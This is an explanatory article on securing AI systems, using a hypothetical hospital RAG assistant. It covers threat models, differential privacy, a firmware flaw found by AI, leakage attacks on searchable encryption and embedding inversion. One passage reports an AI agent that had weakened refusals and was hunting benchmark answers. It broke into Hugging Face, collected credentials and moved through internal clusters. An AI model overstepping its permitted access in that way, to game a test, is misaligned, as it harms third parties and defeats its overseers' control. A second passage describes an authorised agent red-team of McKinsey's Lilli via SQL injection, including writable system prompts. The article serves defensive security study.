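# Security of AI systems, secure search, and the use of AI in cybersecurity

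## What there is to protect, and from whom

Computer security is the practice of protecting information and machines from people who would read, change or disable them without permission. Textbooks divide its aims into confidentiality (only people with permission can read the data), integrity (data and programs stay as their owners intended) and availability (the system works when someone needs it). Artificial intelligence (AI) systems hold valuable models and often sensitive data, so they need protection like any other computer system. Defenders and attackers also use AI to find flaws in software, to repair them, and to break into networks or guard them.

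AI systems face many of the same threats as any other computer system. Machine learning adds threats that arise from its statistical, data-based nature, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An attacker can tamper with a model's training data, craft an input that makes the model misbehave, or extract private information from it, often without breaking into any machine.

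### A hospital assistant

Suppose a hospital research group studies heart disease and wants to query its patients' notes. It licenses a language model from a company, trains it a little further on notes that its doctors have annotated, and runs it on a computing cluster that a cloud provider operates and other research teams also use.

A model consists of weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it turns input into output. A large model has billions of them, stored in files. Anyone who copies the files can run the model without repeating the training.

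The model's weights do not contain last week's admissions, so the assistant has to look them up. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. Ahead of time, software cuts the documents into chunks, computes an embedding of each chunk and stores the embeddings in a vector database. When a user asks a question, the system computes its embedding, fetches the chunks whose embeddings are closest to it and adds them to the model's input before the model answers. To make a new note available, the system only has to add it to the database.

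An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, none with an obvious meaning on its own. In a simplified embedding with only two numbers, the first might stand roughly for "heart" and the second for "infection". If a researcher types "heart attack", that text gets the embedding (0.8, 0.2).

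| Note in the database | Embedding | Distance from the query |
|---|---|---|
| "myocardial infarction, stent placed" | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.14 |
| "endocarditis, six weeks of antibiotics" | (0.7, 0.7) | 0.51 |
| "pneumonia, home after a week" | (0.2, 0.9) | 0.92 |

The distance is the straight-line distance between two points. For the top note it is √((0.8 − 0.9)² + (0.2 − 0.1)²) ≈ 0.14. Vector search finds the stored embeddings nearest to the query's embedding, and here it returns the infarction note, which shares no word with the query. Many systems compare the angle between the two embeddings instead of the distance, which gives the same order here. The search works because embeddings reflect the meaning of the notes, but this also makes them sensitive, since each embedding reveals something about its note.

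### What the group can lose

Each part of this system is an asset, and a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability looks different for each.

| Asset | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A thief runs the licensed model for free and studies it for weak points | Altered weights give wrong or rigged answers | The assistant stops until the group restores a clean copy |
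| Training data | Annotated patient notes leak, directly or through the model's answers | Planted examples teach the model something false | The group cannot retrain or check the model |
| Patient notes and their embeddings | Outsiders read diagnoses | A changed dose or allergy turns up in answers as fact | Researchers cannot search |
| Queries | A rival learns the research idea, or that a certain patient is under study | An altered question fetches the wrong patients | A flood of costly requests crowds out real ones |
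| Credentials (passwords, access tokens) | An intruder logs in as a researcher | An intruder widens an account's rights | Staff cannot log in |
| Software underneath | An attacker learns which versions run, and so which flaws to try | Tampered software undermines every protection above it | Machines do not start |

These losses differ in how far the group can undo them. It can change a password in a minute and restore weights from a backup, but it cannot make a leaked diagnosis secret again. Integrity losses may go unnoticed, and they can happen without an attacker. *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), describes silent data corruption, in which a defective chip that factory testing missed returns wrong results without an error message. The draft also ranks tampering with firmware, the software that starts a machine before its operating system loads,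 among the most serious threats to an AI data centre. Malicious code in firmware can survive reinstalling the operating system and even replacing the disk.

For generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues add misuse to the classic list. Here the attacker wants the model to do something its owner has forbidden, and may have no interest in the patients' data.

### Who might attack

An outside criminal wants money, and can get it by selling records or by locking the hospital out of its machines and demanding a ransom. A state intelligence service has more patience and a larger budget. It may want the model's weights more than the notes, and it can begin its attack long before the group switches anything on. Guo and Tomlinson list nation-states among those who plant backdoors in servers, accelerators and networking equipment on the way to the customer.

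Insiders such as contractors and administrators already have access, so they can steal data, sabotage it or expose it by accident. The damage may be the same in each case.

The cloud provider is a more unusual adversary because the group has a contract with it and depends on it. Cryptographers often model such a party as an honest-but-curious server, which follows the agreed protocol exactly but tries to learn whatever it can from the data it handles. This provider would never falsify a search result, but it, its staff or its government might read the queries. The model assumes a mild adversary, so a scheme proven secure under it can fail against a server that also returns false results.

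A malicious contributor of data doesn't need to log in to the hospital's systems. Good training data is scarce and training is expensive, so developers use datasets and pre-trained models from third parties, and an attacker can plant false examples or code in them. In July 2026, an intruder used planted code to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for the public. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset exploited weaknesses in Hugging Face's data-processing software to run code there. The intruder then collected credentials, moved through several internal clusters over a weekend and gained access to a limited set of internal datasets.

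That intruder was an AI agent, a program in which a model chooses and carries out a series of actions without a person approving each one. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) identified the agent as a combination of its own models, which were being tested internally with weakened refusals and had gone looking for the answers to a benchmark. No person had chosen Hugging Face as a target. A hospital with no enemies could likewise be attacked by an agent if its data were useful for the agent's task. Agents that an organisation runs itself also belong on the list. Guo and Tomlinson count them as insiders because they act autonomously, and the hospital's assistant would qualify once it could send messages or run code.

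### Threat models

A threat model specifies which assets need protection, who might attack them, what those attackers know and can do, and which parties the defender trusts. Without one, the claim that a system is secure is too incomplete to be true or false. For example, encrypting a hospital's disks protects patient notes from a burglar who steals a drive, but not from an administrator who logs in to the running machine.

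Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life when the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. These categories make the threat to the hospital specific enough to test. For example, the attacker might be a visiting researcher who is allowed to question the finished assistant but cannot open the database. The researcher knows a neighbour's name and date of admission, and wants to find out whether the neighbour is among the heart patients. This is membership inference, or working out whether a given person's record is in the data. Palanisamy and colleagues point out that rankings, similarity scores and citations can reveal that a document is in the index even when its text is hidden, so hiding the notes does not rule out the attack.

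A threat model also has to specify whose security is at stake. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "trust dilemma" on shared machines. The hospital wants to keep its notes private, the company that owns the model wants to protect the weights, and the cloud provider wants protection from malicious code its customers might bring in. Measures that protect one party can harm another. The draft recommends logging users' queries and the model's responses so that the operator can spot anyone copying a model by querying it at scale. But that log also creates a second copy of the hospital's most sensitive questions, and Palanisamy and colleagues list query logs among the places where RAG systems leak.

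### What encryption leaves open

Encryption turns data into ciphertext, which nobody can read without the key. Encryption at rest protects files on a disk, and encryption in transit protects messages crossing a network. In the comparison by Palanisamy and colleagues, these two are the main privacy guarantee of centralised RAG, the common arrangement in which the documents, index and model are all in the cloud.

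The guarantee stops when the query "heart attack" reaches the server. The query leaves the researcher's laptop encrypted, but the server decrypts it because an ordinary server cannot compute an embedding from ciphertext. The server also needs the notes' embeddings in readable form to measure their distance from the query, and it passes the readable text of the closest notes to the model. It encrypts the answer before sending it back. Until then, all this data is unencrypted in the machine's memory, a state specialists call "data in use". An administrator with sufficient rights can read it there, and so can an intruder who has gained those rights. Guo and Tomlinson warn that on shared hardware, a graphics processor whose memory the operator has not properly cleared can also expose remnants of one customer's data to another.

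Two technologies are meant to address this gap. Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on encrypted data, and trusted execution environments are areas of a processor that the machine's operator should be unable to read.

### Differential privacy

Encryption does not prevent leaks through information that the hospital publishes on purpose. Suppose it publishes a weekly count of patients with a rare complication. The count rises from 12 to 13, and a colleague knows that only one patient joined the study between the two counts. The colleague now knows that this patient has the complication.

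Differential privacy limits what such an output can reveal by adding chance to it. Let M be a randomised procedure that publishes a result, and let D and D′ be any two databases that differ in one person's record. M is differentially private with parameter ε (epsilon) if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

Adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, where e is about 2.718. At ε = 0 the result cannot depend on anybody's record, so it is useless. The factor is about 1.11 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1 and 148 at ε = 5. A system with a large ε satisfies the definition but protects hardly anyone. An attacker who starts with even odds on whether a patient is in the data can end up at most 52.5% sure after seeing a result with ε = 0.1, 73% sure with ε = 1, and more than 99% sure with ε = 5.

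The standard way to protect a count is to add random noise with an average size of 1/ε. With ε = 0.1, the published number is off by 10 on average, which makes a count of 13 useless but hardly changes a count of 13,000. Repeated answers weaken the protection because their epsilons add up, so ten counts at ε = 0.1 can reveal as much as one count at ε = 1.

Differential privacy protects only what a person's own record adds to the results. If a study finds that smokers have more heart attacks, an insurer can still draw conclusions about a smoker who never took part. Differential privacy suits statistics and trained models better than an assistant's everyday searches, because a researcher who asks for one patient's note wants an answer that depends entirely on that record.

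### Flaws in the software underneath

All of these protections run on software, and software has flaws. A vulnerability is a flaw that affects security, an exploit is a working way to use it, and a patch is the change that removes it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about and so has not patched. Once a vulnerability is public, it normally gets a CVE number, which identifies it in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue so that people can be sure they are discussing the same flaw.

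CVE-2026-97631 is a recent case that could affect the hospital's cluster. The flaw is in the part of EDK II that lets a machine load its operating system over a network. EDK II is open-source code from which most hardware makers build their firmware. The faulty calculation dates from April 2008, according to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026). Google's engineers found the flaw in May 2026 with a review system built on the company's Gemini models, and an unreleased Anthropic model found it separately in early September. Google's team also wrote an exploit that, in the laboratory, made a machine start an unsigned operating system while Secure Boot, the check that should prevent this, was on. The project that maintains EDK II published a warning on 22 October and rated the flaw 9.5 out of 10.

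That score should be read alongside a threat model. The attacker needs no password but has to reach the machine over the network during the short time it is starting up. An attacker who does so can certainly crash it, but also has to know the exact firmware version to run code on it. A stranger on the internet may be unable to do this, but an intruder already inside the provider's network is much better placed.

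The hospital may still be exposed even though a patch exists, because each manufacturer has to build the fix into new firmware for each of its models and the provider then has to install it. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that this could take months. Meanwhile, attackers can read the public warning.

### Where AI is both target and tool

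Securing AI means protecting systems such as the hospital's assistant, while using AI for security means, for instance, having a model search firmware for flaws. These are separate jobs, but they overlap because an AI platform is itself software that AI can search for flaws. Trend Micro reports in *Introducing ÆSIR* that its AI system, working with human experts, has found 21 CVEs since mid-2025 in AI infrastructure from NVIDIA, Tencent and others.

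A case from February 2026 resembles the hospital's situation. The consulting firm McKinsey's internal assistant, Lilli, offers the firm's more than 43,000 employees chat and RAG over its own research. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* recounts that the security start-up aimed an autonomous AI agent at Lilli with no credentials or human guidance, and that within two hours the agent could read and write the entire production database. DHInsights' *Autonomous agent hacks McKinsey's AI platform in two hours* (2026) notes that a vulnerability programme had invited such tests, so the attack was not criminal. The flaw was an SQL injection, a decades-old type in which a database executes part of a user's input as a command.

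Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* lists 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 confidential files and 3.68 million document chunks from the RAG system among the exposed data. McKinsey disputes part of this. According to ig.technology, the firm said that the underlying files were stored separately and never at risk, and that an investigation with an outside forensics company had found no evidence of compromised client data. Both companies have an interest in their version of events, since CodeWall has a product to advertise and McKinsey has clients to reassure.

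The same database held 95 system prompts, the standing instructions that govern how Lilli answers, and the agent could have rewritten them. Without installing any new code, an intruder could have changed the advice that tens of thousands of consultants received. McKinsey fixed the vulnerability within a day, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours*.

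## Keyword search over encrypted documents

Searchable symmetric encryption (SSE) lets a client store encrypted documents on someone else's server and search them by keyword without giving the server the key. For example, a hospital's cloud provider could return every note that mentions "heart" without being able to read the notes or the word. But the provider still sees patterns, such as which encrypted files each search returns, and with enough outside knowledge it can sometimes infer the keywords from them.

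*Practical Techniques for Searches on Encrypted Data* (Song, Wagner and Perrig, 2000) described the first scheme for keyword search over encrypted documents, in which the server scans every document for each query. *Searchable Symmetric Encryption* (Curtmola, Garay and colleagues, 2006) replaced this scan with an encrypted index, so the server's work per returned document does not grow with the size of the collection. The paper also introduced the security definition that most later research uses.

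### How a search works

Suppose the hospital has three notes and four keywords.

| Note | Keywords | Label on the server |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | aspirin, heart, diabetes | B |
| 2 | aspirin, heart | C |
| 3 | aspirin, infection | A |

A typical scheme works as follows.

1. The client, here the hospital's own computer, builds an index that lists the matching notes for each keyword: aspirin 1, 2, 3; heart 1, 2; diabetes 1; infection 3.
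2. It encrypts the notes, gives them random labels and encrypts the index. A function that depends on the secret key turns each keyword into a meaningless string, and the index entry for the keyword sits under that string. The client uploads everything and can delete its own copy.
3. To search for "heart", the client computes the string for "heart" and sends it to the server as a search token.
4. The server looks up the token. The token unlocks that one entry of the index, which contains the labels B and C, and the server sends back those two encrypted files.
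5. The client decrypts them.

Before the first search, the server has three unreadable files, whose sizes it knows, and an encrypted index of seven keyword-note pairs. A researcher then searches for diabetes, heart, aspirin, heart again and infection. The server sees this:

| Query | Token | Files returned | Number of files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c91e | B | 1 |
| 2 | 7f2a | B, C | 2 |
| 3 | 03bd | A, B, C | 3 |
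| 4 | 7f2a | B, C | 2 |
| 5 | e45c | A | 1 |

The search pattern shows which queries are for the same keyword, here queries 2 and 4. The access pattern is the list of files that each query returns. The volume is the number of files returned, although some researchers also use the word for the files' sizes.

### Leakage functions

Curtmola and colleagues made such disclosures part of the security definition. The designer of a scheme defines a leakage function L, which specifies what the server may learn at setup and from each query. In the example, the leakage at setup is the number and sizes of the files and the size of the index. For query 4, it is "same keyword as query 2; files B and C".

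The scheme is secure with respect to a leakage function L if a simulator that receives only the output of L can produce a fake index, fake files and fake tokens that no efficient observer can distinguish from the real ones. The server could therefore compute from the leakage alone anything it can compute from the real data.

A proof of this kind does not show that the leakage is harmless. A scheme that revealed every keyword would satisfy the definition if its leakage function included every keyword. Leakage-abuse attacks exploit the leakage that the definition permits, and *More Than You Expect!* (2026) extends them to encrypted vector search.

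### Recovering the keywords

Suppose an administrator at the cloud provider has found an old unencrypted backup of the three notes. In the backup, aspirin is the only keyword that appears in three notes and heart is the only one that appears in two. Token 03bd must therefore mean aspirin, and 7f2a must mean heart. Diabetes and infection each appear in one note, so the administrator cannot use the result counts to tell c91e from e45c.

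A co-occurrence matrix breaks the tie. The administrator counts how many notes in the backup contain each pair of keywords:

| | aspirin | heart | diabetes | infection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aspirin | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| heart | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| diabetes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| infection | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The administrator can build the same kind of matrix for tokens from the access pattern, since two tokens co-occur whenever their results share a file. Token c91e shares file B with the token for heart, while e45c shares no file with it. So c91e means diabetes and e45c means infection, and the administrator has read all five queries without breaking any encryption.

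With hundreds of keywords, the attacker looks for the assignment of keywords to tokens that makes the token matrix T and the keyword matrix K agree best. If p(i) is the keyword assigned to token i, one version of the problem is to minimise the sum of (T_ij − K_p(i)p(j))² over all pairs i and j. This is a quadratic assignment problem, for which no fast exact method is known, so attackers use approximate methods.

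### The known-data rate

The administrator knew every note, which researchers call a known-data rate of 1. The rate is the share of the client's documents that the attacker has in readable form. An administrator who had only note 3 would have a rate of one third and would get a count of 1 for aspirin, which would point to the wrong tokens.

Islam, Kuzu and Kantarcioglu published the first co-occurrence attack in 2012, and Cash and colleagues added result counts in their 2015 count attack. Many later papers cited these attacks as a reason to prefer slower schemes that hide the access pattern. In *Revisiting Leakage Abuse Attacks* (2020), Blackstone, Kamara and Moataz showed that both attacks require the attacker to already know most of the documents. The 2012 attack needed 70% of the documents to recover 5% of the queries. The original count attack recovered 40% of the queries with 80% of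 the documents but none with 75%, and an improved version needed 75% to recover 40%. On the Enron emails, a public collection of company mail that most of this research uses, neither attack recovered keywords that matched fewer than 20 emails, even when the attacker knew every email.

It is also unclear how an attacker would get 75% of the documents, because the client normally deletes its readable copy after uploading. A break-in at the client might expose old search results stored there, but Blackstone and colleagues point out that a client keeping 75% of its data locally could search most of it without the server.

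They then built better attacks, two of which achieved high recovery rates for frequent keywords when the attacker knew only 5% of the documents. One used file labels and the other used file sizes. Recovery fell sharply for rare keywords, in some settings to zero, so a search for "diabetes" would be at more risk from these attacks than a search for a rare syndrome. Under practical assumptions, recovery was reasonable only for frequent keywords in a scheme that reveals both the labels and the sizes of matching files.

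An attacker who can add documents, for example by sending messages that the hospital files automatically, needs no prior knowledge of the collection. Blackstone and colleagues designed two such injection attacks, which recover a chosen query after the attacker plants roughly 4 to 16 kilobytes of text.

### Adding and deleting documents

Hospital notes change every day, so a practical scheme has to support updates, which create new leakage. Suppose the hospital adds a fourth note that mentions "heart". In a simple scheme, the server can test the old token 7f2a against the new index entry, and a match reveals that the new note fits an earlier search. Forward privacy prevents the server from linking newly added files to past queries in this way. Backward privacy limits what later searches reveal about deleted files. After the hospital deletes note 2, a search for "heart" should not show that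 the note used to match.

Backward privacy has three levels, of which level I leaks the least. Haltiwanger and Hoang (2024) note in *Exploiting Update Leakage in Searchable Symmetric Encryption* that level I schemes are slow, and that designers pursued backward privacy on the intuition that less leakage is safer, with no attack to test that intuition against.

Schemes with forward and backward privacy issue fresh tokens after updates, so two searches for "heart" look unrelated. But if the searches are a day apart, they still return nearly the same files, with nearly the same sizes. *Leakage-Abuse Attacks Against Forward and Backward Private Searchable Symmetric Encryption* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) uses this similarity to group queries for the same keyword. Its frequency matching attack then compares how often each group appears with how often people search for each word. With search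 frequencies for a single period, the attack recovered only 1.8% of the queries, because many words are about equally popular. With frequencies for 24 periods, it recovered between 63.5% and 93.4%, because few words rise and fall in popularity at the same times.

A second attack by Xu and colleagues uses the number and sizes of added files. It recovered up to 36.8% of the queries when the attacker knew half of the added files and the client had removed up to 30% of its files. Haltiwanger and Hoang used the frequency of updates to improve an existing attack by 5% against schemes with level II or III backward privacy, and by up to 25% against schemes with forward privacy alone. Backward privacy therefore reduces what an attacker gains from updates, but it does not remove the older leakage from searches.

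### An observer who comes and goes

Most of these attacks assume that someone watches the server continuously. An intruder may prefer to watch for a day and then stop to avoid detection. By the next visit, the client has added, deleted and perhaps re-encrypted files, and the intruder can no longer match the old tokens and files with the new ones.

*Peekaboo, I See Your Queries* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that connects the visits. Within each visit, the attack groups queries whose results overlap strongly. It then computes a co-occurrence matrix for the groups and matches it with the matrix from another visit. This works because words that often appear together before an update usually still do so afterwards, even if every file looks different to the server. Finally, the attack assigns keywords to the combined groups using similar documents and search frequencies.

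The experiments used the Enron emails and a mailing list for the Lucene search software. Nie and colleagues randomly gave half of each day's emails to the client and half to the attacker. The client searched for the 500 keywords that matched the most emails. When the attacker watched 10,000 queries on one day out of every ten, the best version of the attack identified about 90% of the queries from access patterns and about 50% from file sizes alone. Xu and colleagues' frequency matching attack identified about 35% from access patterns. With 3,000 keywords, the new attack's accuracy on the Enron emails fell from more than 95% to 70%.

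This attacker had a large advantage because it knew the true frequencies at which the simulated client searched for each keyword. Shorter or fewer visits by the attacker reduce the accuracy in some settings, so detecting intruders early is a partial defence, but a single visit can be enough when the attacker uses access patterns.

### Queries with several keywords

People often search for several words at once. If a researcher asks for notes with both "heart" and "diabetes", many efficient schemes first find the notes that match the rarer keyword and then keep those that also match the other. The server then learns how many notes match the rarer keyword and which other queries have the same rarest keyword.

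*S-Leak* (Su, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-stage attack on these queries. The attacker first identifies each query's rarest keyword from its result count and how often it recurs in other queries. The attacker then discards keyword combinations that people are unlikely to search for, and finally uses the full query's access pattern to choose among the rest. Discarding combinations matters because even 100 keywords form 161,700 combinations of three. In a test with 100 keywords, the attack found at least one keyword in 95.15% of the queries, at least two in 82.57% and all three in 58%. With 200 keywords and 100,000 queries on the Enron emails, the same figures were about 85%, 61% and 34%.

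Even one recovered keyword may reveal too much about a hospital's searches. A server that identifies "HIV" in a three-word query has sensitive information even if the other two words stay hidden.

### What the operating system reveals

Leakage functions usually describe the messages between client and server, but a cloud provider also controls the operating system and can watch which files programs open. *Improved Leakage Abuse Attacks in Searchable Symmetric Encryption with eBPF Monitoring* (Dimobi, 2026) tests this using eBPF, a Linux feature that administrators normally use for debugging and measuring performance. The test ran a forward-private scheme on 100 Enron emails. An attack that used only result counts recovered 77.8% of the keywords and confused several that each matched 12 emails. An attack that also used the names of the opened files recovered all the keywords.

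The result depends heavily on the set-up, in which the software left the original file names on the encrypted files and the attacker already knew which emails contained which keywords. Random names would have prevented the direct match, though the server would still have seen which files each query opened. The experiment is better evidence about careless implementation than about the strength of the encryption, but it is still relevant to a hospital, whose security would also depend on the implementation.

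### How realistic is the attacker's knowledge?

Recent attacks can use documents similar to the client's instead of the client's own. Nie and colleagues suggest that an insider with a comparable email archive or a competitor with a similar database could supply such documents. Su and colleagues' attacker typically found at least one keyword in more than half of the queries even with search frequencies 200 weeks out of date. Blackstone and colleagues called the early attacks mostly theoretical but advised designers to take such attacks seriously because attacks tend to improve. Their own work reduced the share of documents an attacker needed from about 80% to 5% in the most favourable case.

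Damie, Leger and colleagues, in *The statistical nature of leakage in SSE schemes* (2023), doubt that an attacker can so easily find documents similar to the client's. Most experiments randomly split a single collection between client and attacker, so both halves have the same writers, subjects and dates. They consider this unrealistic, though useful for a cautious estimate of the risk. If the client is a hospital, an attacker who finds another hospital's notes will have a different mix of patients and abbreviations.

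They also show that chance limits the attacker. If each document is a random draw that contains two given keywords together with probability p, the pair appears in np of n documents, give or take √(np(1 − p)). When p is 1%, the pair appears in 10 of 1,000 notes, give or take 3, and in 1,000 of 100,000 notes, give or take 31. The relative error is ten times larger for the small index. The attacker cannot remove this error by collecting more documents elsewhere, because it comes from the client's own collection.

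Damie and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the size of the index, and give a method for estimating a safe maximum from a sample of an organisation's documents. Such an estimate seems more useful to the hospital than a success rate measured on Enron emails. It still depends on which documents the attacker has. A readable backup from before the hospital adopted encryption would be much more dangerous than another hospital's notes.

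### Defences and their costs

Padding hides volume by adding dummy data. Nie and colleagues tested it by rounding up file sizes. They put the attack's accuracy under this defence above 40% in their abstract, but describe a fall from about 50% to about 20% in their detailed results. Padding file sizes does nothing against an attacker who sees the access pattern. Su and colleagues tested a scheme that rounds up the number of results to a power of 2, 3 or 4 and partly hides which files the server opens. The scheme reduced their attack's accuracy by 5% to 22%.

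Making every keyword return as many files as the most common one would hide the count completely but waste a great deal of space and traffic. Grouping keywords that return similar numbers of files, and padding only within each group, wastes less. In the hospital example, aspirin and heart could form one group and both return three files, while diabetes and infection form another and return one each.

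*SWiSSSE* (Gui, Paterson and colleagues, 2024) combines this grouping with delayed write-backs. After a search, the client keeps the retrieved files in a small local store. It later re-encrypts a random selection of them and writes them to new addresses on the server, so that the next search for the same keyword accesses different addresses. The scheme protects the encrypted documents as well as the index. Many earlier defences protected only the index, so they still leaked the access pattern when the client fetched the files.

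The size of the groups determines both the cost and the protection. These are the results on the Enron emails when the client writes back half of its local store at a time:

| Keywords per group | Extra index storage | Extra communication | Frequent-keyword queries recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.9% | 0.9% | 98.7% |
| 100 | 8.1% | 1.7% | 84.9% |
| 200 | 17.0% | 3.6% | 56.3% |
| 400 | 36.1% | 7.9% | 26.5% |

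Gui and colleagues consider the last setting safe because their test gave the attacker more leakage than a real server would see. But the protection is sensitive to the settings, and recovery rose from 26.5% to 86.3% when the client wrote back 60% of its store instead of 50%. With client and server on the same machine, searches took two to four times as long as in an unencrypted database.

Oblivious RAM (ORAM) hides the access pattern more thoroughly. In Path ORAM, a common design, the server stores encrypted blocks in a tree, and the client keeps a record of which branch holds each block. To read one block, the client downloads the whole branch, assigns the block to a new random branch, re-encrypts everything it downloaded and writes it back. The server sees a random branch each time, even if the client reads the same block twice. The traffic per document must grow at least logarithmically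 with the number of documents, and a typical design needs a separate exchange for each document.

ORAM does not hide how much data a query returns. Blackstone and colleagues showed that attacks based on volume work against it too, so a client has to add padding to hide the volume. Gui and colleagues compared the overhead of fetching the 522 documents that match a keyword in a collection of 400,000. Every method except SWiSSSE padded the result to the largest possible size.

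| Method | Server storage | Sent to server | Sent back |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWiSSSE | 1.4 GB | 16 KB | 1.0 MB |
| A separate copy of each document for every keyword in it | 42 GB | 1.1 MB | 68 MB |
| Path ORAM | 5.3 GB | 3.0 GB | 3.0 GB |

The unencrypted collection is only 1.3 GB. At these settings, a client that wanted the protection of padded ORAM would transfer less data by downloading the whole encrypted collection for each search and searching it locally.

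## Searching by meaning without revealing the query

Vector search finds notes that keyword search misses, but the server has to compare embeddings to do it. Encrypting the hospital's notes but leaving their embeddings readable would protect little, because an attacker can often reconstruct a text from its embedding.

### Turning embeddings back into text

An attacker who steals an embedding can try to recover the text it was made from, which researchers call embedding inversion. In vec2text, the best-known method, the attacker trains a language model to predict a text from its embedding, as *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) explains. The attacker can make training examples by embedding public texts, and then runs the trained model on the stolen embedding.

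Other attacks guess the text. A language model proposes sentences, and the attacker embeds each one, keeps those closest to the stolen embedding and asks the model for variations on them. Hua, Chen and colleagues tried this in *Pointing the Way, Hiding the Destination* (2026) on a passage about the U.S. High School Bowling Foundation. The reconstruction began "US Bowling Foundation" and correctly described a nonprofit organisation.

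*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) tested vec2text on texts of 60 to 80 characters. From the embeddings of OpenAI's commercial model text-embedding-3-small, vec2text recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general instructions exactly, apart from capitalization and spacing. These figures don't give a recovery rate for clinical notes, which are usually longer, but an attacker wouldn't need a note's exact wording to learn a diagnosis.

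All the reconstruction attacks that *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) compares need either access to the embedding model or some leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. Attackers can easily get access to the model if it is sold to the public. Adding random noise to the embeddings stops the standard attacks, but *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) describes an attacker who learns to remove the noise using only noisy embeddings.

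### Four situations

The right protection depends on who owns the documents and who searches them. Hua and colleagues sort private search systems into four situations.

| Situation | Example | What has to stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| An owner searches its own data on an untrusted cloud | The hospital rents storage for its notes | Notes and queries, from the cloud |
| Anyone searches a public collection | A patient looks up symptoms on the web | Queries, from the search engine |
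| Servers that do not collude each hold part of the data | Two companies each store a meaningless share of the notes | Notes and queries, from each company |
| A provider serves its private collection to outside users | A publisher sells access to a medical library | Queries, from the publisher; unpaid documents, from the user |

In the third situation, the owner can split the number 5 into 12 and −7 and give one part to each server. Either part alone looks random, yet the servers can compute on their parts and the client can add up the results. The protection ends if the two companies compare their data.

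### Computing scores on encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with numbers it cannot read. Vector search often scores documents by the dot product, which multiplies the corresponding numbers of two embeddings and adds up the results. For embeddings of equal magnitude, a higher dot product means a closer match.

Suppose the query is (2, 1) and the server holds two documents with the embeddings (1, 3) and (4, 0). The client encrypts the query's two numbers and sends E(2) and E(1). The server can multiply a ciphertext by a number it knows and add two ciphertexts together, so it computes:

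- for the first document, 1 × E(2) + 3 × E(1) = E(5)
- for the second document, 4 × E(2) + 0 × E(1) = E(8)

The client decrypts the scores 5 and 8 and learns that the second document matches better. The server sees neither the query nor the scores. It also cannot recognise a repeated query from the ciphertexts, because the encryption is randomised and produces a different E(2) each time.

In this example the server can read the documents' embeddings, which is acceptable if it owns them. If the hospital's cloud must not read them either, the server has to multiply ciphertexts by ciphertexts, which is slower. Ranking is also difficult because the server cannot directly compare encrypted scores. *PRAG* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) encrypts both the query and the document embeddings and replaces comparisons with polynomials, which need only addition and multiplication. On 100,000 items, the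 system answered in under 1.29 seconds with a recall of 72.45%. When the client helped with the ranking, recall rose to 74.45% but answering took about 7.9 seconds.

### Fetching a record without naming it

Once the client knows which document it wants, asking for it by name would reveal the choice. Private information retrieval (PIR) lets the client fetch the document without revealing which one it wants. Suppose two servers each hold the same four items, the numbers 5, 9, 6 and 12, and the client wants the third.

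1. The client picks a random set of positions, say {1, 4}, and asks server A for the sum of those items. Server A returns 5 + 12 = 17.
2. It adds position 3 to the set and asks server B for the sum over {1, 3, 4}. Server B returns 5 + 6 + 12 = 23.
3. It subtracts and gets 23 − 17 = 6, the third item.

If the random set already contains position 3, the client removes it from the set sent to server B and subtracts server B's answer from server A's. Each server sees a random set that is equally likely whichever item the client wants. If the servers compared their sets, they would find that only position 3 differs, so they must not collude.

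PIR can also work with one server if the client uses homomorphic encryption. The client sends E(0), E(0), E(1), E(0), and the server computes 5 × E(0) + 9 × E(0) + 6 × E(1) + 12 × E(0) = E(6).

### Oblivious transfer

PIR hides which item the client chooses but does not by itself stop the client from learning more than one. A publisher that charges per document also needs to enforce that limit, which oblivious transfer does. Suppose the publisher has encrypted three documents with the keys 41, 87 and 22. After an oblivious transfer, the client has the key 87 and knows nothing about the other two keys, while the publisher knows it handed over one key but not which one.

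A classic construction for two documents uses public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt with a public key but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt. The user sends two public keys whose product must equal a number the publisher has fixed. This constraint lets the user know the private key for either one, but not for both. The publisher encrypts each document's key with the corresponding public key and sends both ciphertexts. The user can decrypt only one, and the publisher cannot tell which.

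### Why the cost grows with the collection

In single-server PIR, the server has to process all four items, because skipping one would reveal that the client did not want it. Encrypted scoring also has to process every item, unless the protocol reveals something about the query or does some of the work in advance.

Ordinary vector search is fast because it skips almost all of the stored embeddings. A common index, the hierarchical navigable small world (HNSW) graph, links each embedding to its near neighbours, and the search moves along these links towards the query. But the route reveals to the server roughly where the query lies.

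One collection used by Hua and colleagues has 2.68 million passages, each represented by 768 numbers, so scoring all of them takes about 2 billion multiplications per query. Packing many numbers into each ciphertext reduces the computation, but it still doubles when the collection doubles in size. Hua and colleagues mention one recent system of this kind that takes minutes per query for a million chunks.

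### Distance-preserving encryption

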